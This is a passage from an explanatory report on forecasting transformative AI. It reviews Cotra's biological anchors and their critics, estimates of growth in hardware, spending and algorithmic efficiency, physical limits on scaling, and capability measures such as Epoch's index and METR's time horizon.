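F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. K × P^α is the number of training examples needed, with K and α estimated from machine-learning theory and experiments. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H might be about a second for a program that predicts the next word, but it could be years for one that learns to make plans lasting years.

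Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to a billion seconds plausible, so she split the range into three anchors. Even the short-horizon anchor, at about 10^32 FLOP, implies roughly 10^16 subjective seconds of training, or more than 300 million years of experience.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in human DNA, about 750 million. The rationale is that training, like evolution, would search for a compact recipe for a mind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the medians and weights in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report.

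| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that developers' spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025. She also set limits, including a million-fold cap on the fall in price and a cap on spending of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. She then calculated, for each year, the chance that someone could afford the training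 run. It was about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She gave her median as 2050, rounded to avoid false precision.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15 to 35 per cent. AI had advanced surprisingly fast, and she thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so some of the shift comes from the changed definition.

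### Which anchors have developers passed?

Google passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP in 2022, when it used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the language model PaLM. PaLM was fluent and fairly versatile, but it was not AGI and did not change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Matching the computation of a human upbringing was therefore not enough with the methods of the time.

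The adjusted anchors are harder to judge. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to published estimates, making it one of the largest training runs with a published figure. That is a twentieth of Cotra's lifetime median, but her figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to account for later improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, five years of progress would multiply Grok 4's effective compute by about 240, to around 10^29 FLOP, well above the lifetime median. At the 30 per cent a year that Cotra expected, the effective total would be only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, still below the median.

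On either calculation, Grok 4 falls far short of the neural-network, genome and evolution anchors. At the faster rate of progress, the leading systems of 2026 probably used the equivalent of about 10^30 FLOP, a hundredth of the short-horizon median. If these systems count as AGI, Cotra's most heavily weighted anchors overestimated the compute needed for AGI, though not necessarily the compute needed to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

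### What went wrong with the 2050 date

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was largely right to treat progress as a smooth product of computing power and better algorithms, and that her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But he considers her date of about 2050 no longer plausible, mainly because she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year, whereas the figure in Epoch's later data is about 200 per cent.

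Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not work on that goal directly. Later research suggested that she should have assumed faster progress than the study found. Efficiency improves more slowly on an old, easy task, where researchers have already found the simple gains, than at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had studied this part of her model least.

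With this and some smaller errors corrected, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times higher. Closing that gap takes about 20 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Alexander reports a similar result from John Crox, who put the newer numbers into a 2023 extension of Cotra's model and got 2030 as the date for AGI.

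This rescues the method only if the anchors are about right, and correcting the growth rate is no evidence that they are. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon length concerns how soon feedback arrives during training, not how long a task takes. Some systems that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do programming tasks that take people hours. This is evidence that short-horizon training can teach a system to do long tasks, which favours the anchors that require less computing power.

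### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that how much one needs doesn't constrain how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. He also pointed out that AI forecasts tend to give a date about thirty years after they are written, whatever the method, as Vinge's 1993 forecast and Cotra's both did.

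The comparison with watts is slightly unfair, because more training compute reliably improves a neural network, while supplying more electricity to the same computation does not. But researchers learned this by training networks of different sizes, not from facts about the brain. The finding supports Cotra's decision to measure progress in FLOP, but not any particular estimate of how many FLOP human-level AI requires.

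Yudkowsky reluctantly offered his own biological comparison. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki summary of the debate, he thought Moravec was wrong to ignore training, and that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, while a child's brain learns as much as it can from each experience. He expected new methods to make AI learn less like evolution and more like a child, which would reduce the compute needed by an amount nobody could predict from a trend. Alexander judged that this shift had not happened by 2026. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 either way, because existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones, and this argument has held up well so far.

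The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Even if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, covering that gap would take almost 13 years, and growth that fast may not last. The economist David Roodman's main criticism, reported in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, which takes a weighted average of rival hypotheses. The weights are judgements, and at most one of the hypotheses can be close to the truth. The average can look moderate even though nobody has an argument for it. Alexander answers that the average barely changes if one keeps only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network that learns over hours to days. This shows that the extreme anchors did little to distort the estimate, but not that the middle one is correct.

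Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Forecasting transformative AI* as the best available way to make a best guess. He conceded that its complexity counts against it and that the method, unlike climate modelling, has little history.

### Can computing power find the algorithm?

No estimate of the brain's power provides a way to write the software. Moravec argued that a lack of computing power had held the software back. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousand-fold, but shrinking budgets kept AI researchers on machines that ran about a million instructions per second, which he compared to the power of an insect's brain. After 1990 their computers doubled in power every year, and programs could soon read text and recognise speech.

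The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields that everyone knew were short of computing power, such as chess and image analysis. Many researchers had avoided these fields and worked on problems where they thought programs were limited by how many facts they had. Faster computers might do little for those problems. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power determined the pace of AI progress, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

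Moravec modeled the trade-off between researchers and hardware. He supposed that 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20. If their funders dismissed all but ten and spent the savings on hardware, those ten would have enough computing power by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to use it. He accepted that AI needs ideas as well as hardware, but still called computer power "the pacing factor".

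Deep learning has since settled much of this argument in Moravec's favour. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Epoch AI points out that many of the methods behind recent progress were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power. Language models also acquired the knowledge that Hanson's researchers had expected to enter by hand, but they acquired it from human writing, which computing power alone could not have supplied. More compute also lets researchers test more ideas, but it can't guarantee that they will find a particular missing idea by a particular year.

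Some forecasters no longer use the brain as their benchmark. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In its 2026 model, the group estimates the effective compute this requires from the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. This target is more useful than the brain in one respect, because researchers can test each new system to see how close it is to the target. But the group still has to decide how long a task a system must complete before it could replace the programmers, and no measurement has settled that.

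## How fast are computing power and algorithms improving, and how long can it last?

A forecaster who has settled on a target, whether it is a brain or an Automated Coder, still needs a growth rate for effective compute to turn it into a date. Genewein and colleagues estimate this rate from three factors. The computation that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency roughly triples. Together they give

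1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this growth down to a factor of 10 a year, or 10 billion in a decade. After that much growth, someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could run more copies than there are people on Earth.

Only the first factor resembles Moore's law, and it is the smallest of the three. It provides about 0.6 of the 3.5 doublings in a year, while spending provides 1.3 and algorithms 1.6. On its own, it would multiply computing power by only about 58 in ten years. However, its record covers six decades, while the other two trends go back only about ten years. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Moore's law takes about two years per doubling, and most of the difference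 came from companies spending more money.

Hardware and spending are fairly easy to measure. Analysts can divide a chip's speed by its price, and add up spending from chip sales and company accounts. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from the improvement in AI that extra compute doesn't explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, from the growth that labour and capital don't explain.

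### How fast do algorithms improve?

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and see how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. The study of image classifiers that Cotra relied on rebuilt 15 well-known models and found a 44-fold fall. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the result depends on the level chosen. If the target is easy, early models could have reached it with a little more compute, so better algorithms look unimportant. Algorithms get nearly all the credit when the target is hard, because early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

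Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single level. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted standard samples of text. They then used a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like increases in N and D, each growing by a constant percentage a year. They estimated the rate of algorithmic progress by finding the percentages that best fit the 231 models. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods doubled effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12,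 effective compute would double every 8. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, or growth of about 2.7-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 14 months for the doubling time.

This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

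A later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. The score rises roughly in a straight line each time training compute is multiplied by the same amount. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

gain = e^(Δb / k)

where k is the slope of that line and Δb is the yearly rise in the score that compute doesn't explain. With their central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the gain is about sixfold. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Because k is in an exponent, small differences in it matter a lot. Llama 2 on its own gives a fourfold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold.

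The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Such lines often rest on very few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would grow about 240 million-fold in a year.

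| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 | about 2 to 5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025) | Cheapest models at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Ho's best guess from many studies | 10 | 2 to 50 |

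These numbers measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Ho's best guess also includes all the training that follows. MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. One way to do this is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. But developers must train the large model first, and copying it doesn't produce a more capable one. A 60-fold catch-up rate therefore suggests that rivals can follow the leaders quickly, but it doesn't measure how fast the leaders advance.

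Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, but one measures the compute needed to train a model and another measures the cost of running one. Genewein and colleagues' threefold figure is cautious. If Ho's best guess of tenfold is right, effective compute grows about 37-fold a year.

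### Better algorithms or better data?

A tenfold gain in training efficiency each year would have compounded to about a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not very different.

Better training data could account for much of the gain, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was also trained on vast amounts of model-written maths, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its benchmark scores. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure internet forums of 2008, but benchmarks don't cover them. If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress comes from tailoring the training data to the benchmarks.

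Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better model design and better data by experiment. They measured the gain from updating GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a modern open model, and the gain from updating the training data from a 2019 collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users to a much larger and better filtered collection from 2025. The better data helped more. They say a "naive" reading of this result is that data engineering produced most of the progress in AI from 2019 to 2024.

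Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-off gain, since a developer can remove the rubbish only once. Gains from specialised data for the later stages of training could last longer, because developers can keep buying or generating it, and AI systems may be able to help make it.

### Gains that need scale

The other explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on small language models. They removed modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the change from older networks to modern ones, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies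 that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared modern transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the leading type before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable 2023 model, it was 352-fold. Developers gained another 3.7-fold from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule of increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. All the other changes the study counted added only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of that, counted in doublings.

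This still leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the older estimate, which better data might account for. The largest transformers in the experiment had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating the trend to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the LSTM runs. The experiment is good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large it becomes.

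Because gains from better algorithms can depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger models with the same modern design. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM of the same size, because the gap widens with scale. They show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are twice as efficient at every scale.

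If compute stopped growing, much of this progress might stop too. At the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the total gain since 2012 comes to about 76-fold, even after adding other studies' estimates for better data and text encoding. That is about 1.5-fold a year, no faster than hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

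usual assumption: capability = A × T

extreme dependence on scale: capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Under the second formula, if T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. Limited compute also makes good ideas harder to recognise, because an invention that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

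Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to expect less of a slowdown. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that use it better, as university researchers already do. There is some evidence that this can work. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. So algorithmic progress would probably slow without growing compute, but it need not stop.

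### When does the money run out?

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because it would soon exceed world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for data centres. If the world spends a round $500 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2026, and world output stays at about $120 trillion, spending growing at that rate would exceed world output in 2032.

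| Year | Spending at 2.5-fold growth | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.5 trillion | 0.4% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1% |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | 2.6% |
| 2029 | $7.8 trillion | 6.5% |
| 2030 | $20 trillion | 16% |
| 2031 | $49 trillion | 41% |
| 2032 | $122 trillion | 102% |

If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the dates move by only nine months. Economic growth of 3 per cent a year would delay the date in the final row by about ten weeks.

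The practical limit comes much earlier. If AI spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 7 per cent of world income by about 2029, similar to the share of national income that Britain spent on building railways at the peak of its boom in 1847. By 2030 AI would take more than half of all investment, since the world invests only about a quarter of its output in houses, roads, factories and everything else. Such growth is therefore very unlikely to continue much beyond 2030, and investors could lose patience well before then.

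They have paid for most of it so far. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in November 2025 that the company would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times its revenue. Cunningham and colleagues report that the leading AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing faster. If OpenAI's revenue grew threefold a year, it would reach that average in about two years, so the spending isn't obviously reckless, but it depends on very fast growth continuing.

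AI could also raise the ceiling by making the economy larger. If AI systems did much of the world's work, output would grow, and some of it could be spent on more computers. So far there is little sign of this. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. For AI to raise the ceiling by 2030, its economic effects would have to grow much faster than these executives expected.

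When spending levels off, effective compute keeps growing, because the same budget buys better chips each year and researchers keep finding better methods. The next table shows several possible growth rates. Its last column gives the time needed to grow 30,000-fold, which is roughly the increase needed to get from the leading systems of 2026 to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

| What keeps growing | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time to grow 30,000-fold |
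|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 | 3.4 months | 32 billion | 4 years |
| Hardware and algorithms (3-fold) | 4.5 | 5.5 months | 3.4 million | 7 years |
| Hardware and algorithms (1.5-fold) | 2.25 | 10 months | 3,300 | 13 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5 | 21 months | 58 | 25 years |

The third row uses the slow algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results suggest. It is probably somewhat pessimistic, since cheaper chips would still allow larger training runs each year. Growth is exponential in every row, but under the trend version of the argument, reaching the target would take about three times as long in the third row as in the first, and the target itself may be too low.

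### Electricity, chips and memory

Even with enough money, physical limits could stop the largest training runs from growing fourfold a year. To find out whether they would, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by the end of the decade in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024).

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (central estimate) |
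|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |

They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible if someone paid for it.

The projection held up well at first. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, which matches the published estimate for Grok 4. At the same pace, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP near the end of 2029. It is less clear whether developers have kept up since Grok 4, because they have published little about the compute used to train their recent models. Ho wrote in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests individual runs may have fallen behind the trend.

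Electricity was the tightest limit in the 2024 study. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, the output of roughly six large nuclear reactors, although a company could split the run between several sites. In early 2025, the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts. A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every year. At that rate, they would reach 6 gigawatts in 2029, about when the projection calls for that much power.

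The world generates far more electricity than this, but AI can't keep doubling its use for long. All data centres together used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and six doublings would take them to nearly all of it. Local opposition is a more immediate problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects over three years were worth $85 billion, a small share of what companies are spending but enough to delay some plans.

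Chip production has kept pace so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.75-fold that the hardware and spending factors together imply. The Epoch researchers expected the bottlenecks to be advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Manufacturers can make more for AI by making less for phones and personal computers, and by late 2025 this was already raising the price of ordinary computer memory. Once they have shifted that capacity, they need new factories to increase production further, and those take years to build.

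AI companies can also train larger models by reallocating the chips they already have. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training runs of its models and most of the rest for experiments. Such a company could make one run nearly ten times larger without buying more chips, but it would have to give up almost all of its experiments, and with them much of its algorithmic progress.

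### Training data

Under the Chinchilla rule, if training compute grows fourfold each year, the model and its training data each double in size. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Three annual doublings from Qwen3 would use nearly all of this text by 2028, within Epoch AI's own range of 2026 to 2032. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the benefit shrinks with each repetition.

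Running out of human text would not necessarily stop progress. Models can write synthetic data, as they did for Qwen3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, so the model generates its own training data. Genewein and colleagues think this could replace human text fairly smoothly. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. A computer can run tests on a program, but there is no such test for a business strategy, and finding out whether one worked may take years.

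Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a stronger form of the objection, that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The author looked hard for a data shortage that would prevent progress from accelerating, and concluded that shortages would slow the acceleration but not stop it. The slowdown would vary by subject. AI could continue to improve quickly at mathematics but slowly at work where good feedback is scarce, so a shortage of data threatens the generality premise at least as much as the growth premise.

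### Time to train

Developers can also train for longer, but beyond a certain point this is counterproductive. A developer usually commits to its chips and methods when a run begins. If it waits, it can start with better ones. Researchers at Epoch AI worked out the trade-off in 2022. Suppose that a run must finish by a fixed date, and that hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of G each year. The run that achieves the most effective compute lasts

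best length in years = 1 / ln(G)

With G at 4.5, the best length for a run is about eight months. A longer run would have to start earlier, with worse chips and methods, and the extra time wouldn't make up for the difference. If only hardware improved, by 1.5-fold a year, the best length would be about two and a half years. Slower progress would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, and lengthening them would recover some of the lost growth, but only once. The 6-gigawatt estimate for 2030 already assumes runs about three times as long as in 2024.

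Delays in moving data also limit how much compute a developer can use to train a model in a given time. Training is a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before, and each step takes at least as long as data needs to pass through the network and between chips. More chips can do more work within a step, but they can't remove this delay. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the limit is 3 × 10^31 FLOP, about 150 times the limit set by electricity, so it is unlikely to matter before 2030.

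### Getting more from a finished model

If training runs stopped growing, developers could still spend more compute when a model is used. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But the extra computation is needed for every question, and it uses the same chips and electricity as training, so heavy use can make the shortage worse.

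Falling costs partly make up for this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have recently fallen even faster, partly because of competition between providers. Lower costs would let almost everyone afford today's best AI and let researchers run far more copies of it, but they would not by themselves make each copy more capable.

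## Do exponentially growing inputs produce exponentially growing ability?

More effective compute helps the argument only if it makes AI more capable. Researchers have measured this return most precisely for one skill, predicting how a text continues. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that their error followed a simple scaling law:

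error = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is training compute and C₀ is a constant estimated from the data. The law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated the error by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, then averaging the results. An error of 2 means the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

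Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The table starts with a model whose error is 2.

| Compute | Error | Typical probability of the right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 times | 1.78 | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.00 | 37% |

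If developers increase training compute fourfold a year, halving the error would take ten years and may not even be possible. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the error reaches zero, because nobody can always predict what a writer will say next.

In his 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the scaling laws show extremely poor returns. He agreed that AI had improved remarkably quickly, but attributed this to explosive growth in resources.

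A common reply is that a small fall in error can greatly expand what people can use a model for. A long task is a chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent increases that to 693 steps.

This doesn't fully answer Ord, because going from 99 to 99.9 per cent means making a tenth as many mistakes. If mistakes fell at the same rate as the error in predicting text, ten times the compute would lengthen the chain by just 12 per cent. The reply works only if the mistakes that matter fall much faster than the average error. This is plausible, because the average covers every word, including many that are easy to guess or impossible to guess, so a model could learn long division and hardly change its average. Developers also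 now use reinforcement learning to train models directly on finishing tasks, which the 2020 formula doesn't cover.

### Chess ratings and weather forecasts

Older evidence from computer chess shows exponential inputs producing much slower gains. The computer scientist Edward Felten described this pattern in a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line.

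Felten suggested that designing better machines might work the same way. Suppose a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. If its intelligence rises from 10 to 1,000 on some scale, its rate of improvement only triples. Intelligence then grows roughly as T × log T, where T is time. This is barely faster than linear growth, so Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

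Chess ratings are logarithmic by design. On the Elo scale, a player 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time, and each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Felten called the rating "the natural measure" of chess skill, but someone who prefers to measure skill by the odds could take the same games as evidence of exponential returns.

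The odds aren't an ideal measure of skill either. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that the best chess programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played. Measured by odds, the programs are infinitely better than any human, but few chess players would accept that description.

Neil Thompson and two colleagues found a similar pattern beyond games in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Across chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement, and steady gains required exponentially more of it. Weather forecasting and oil exploration aren't measured on the Elo scale, so the logarithm in chess ratings can't explain the whole pattern. All five are specialised tasks, however, and a general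 system might use extra compute in ways that a weather model can't.

### The capabilities index

Of the two best-known measures of overall AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises roughly linearly, while the "time horizon" measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rises exponentially.

Epoch AI builds the index with the method behind the capability scores of Ho and colleagues. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is high if scores climb from near zero to near full marks over a narrow range of capability. The expected score is

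score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 per cent. With a slope α of 1, a model two units above D should score 88 per cent and a model one unit below it 27 per cent. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet the scores of the leading models rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-5, which originally scored 2.65, scores 150 on Epoch's current scale, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September 2026. Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their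 own* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index has recently sped up, by a factor of 1.9 on METR's estimate.

This straight line depends on exponential growth in the inputs, because the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If spending levelled off and effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, the index would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14.

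### The time horizon

METR uses human working time as its unit. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

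Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

No existing test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest set as 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest as research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The time a task takes people predicted models' success well. According to METR's summary of the study (2025), models almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but rarely those that take more than about four hours.

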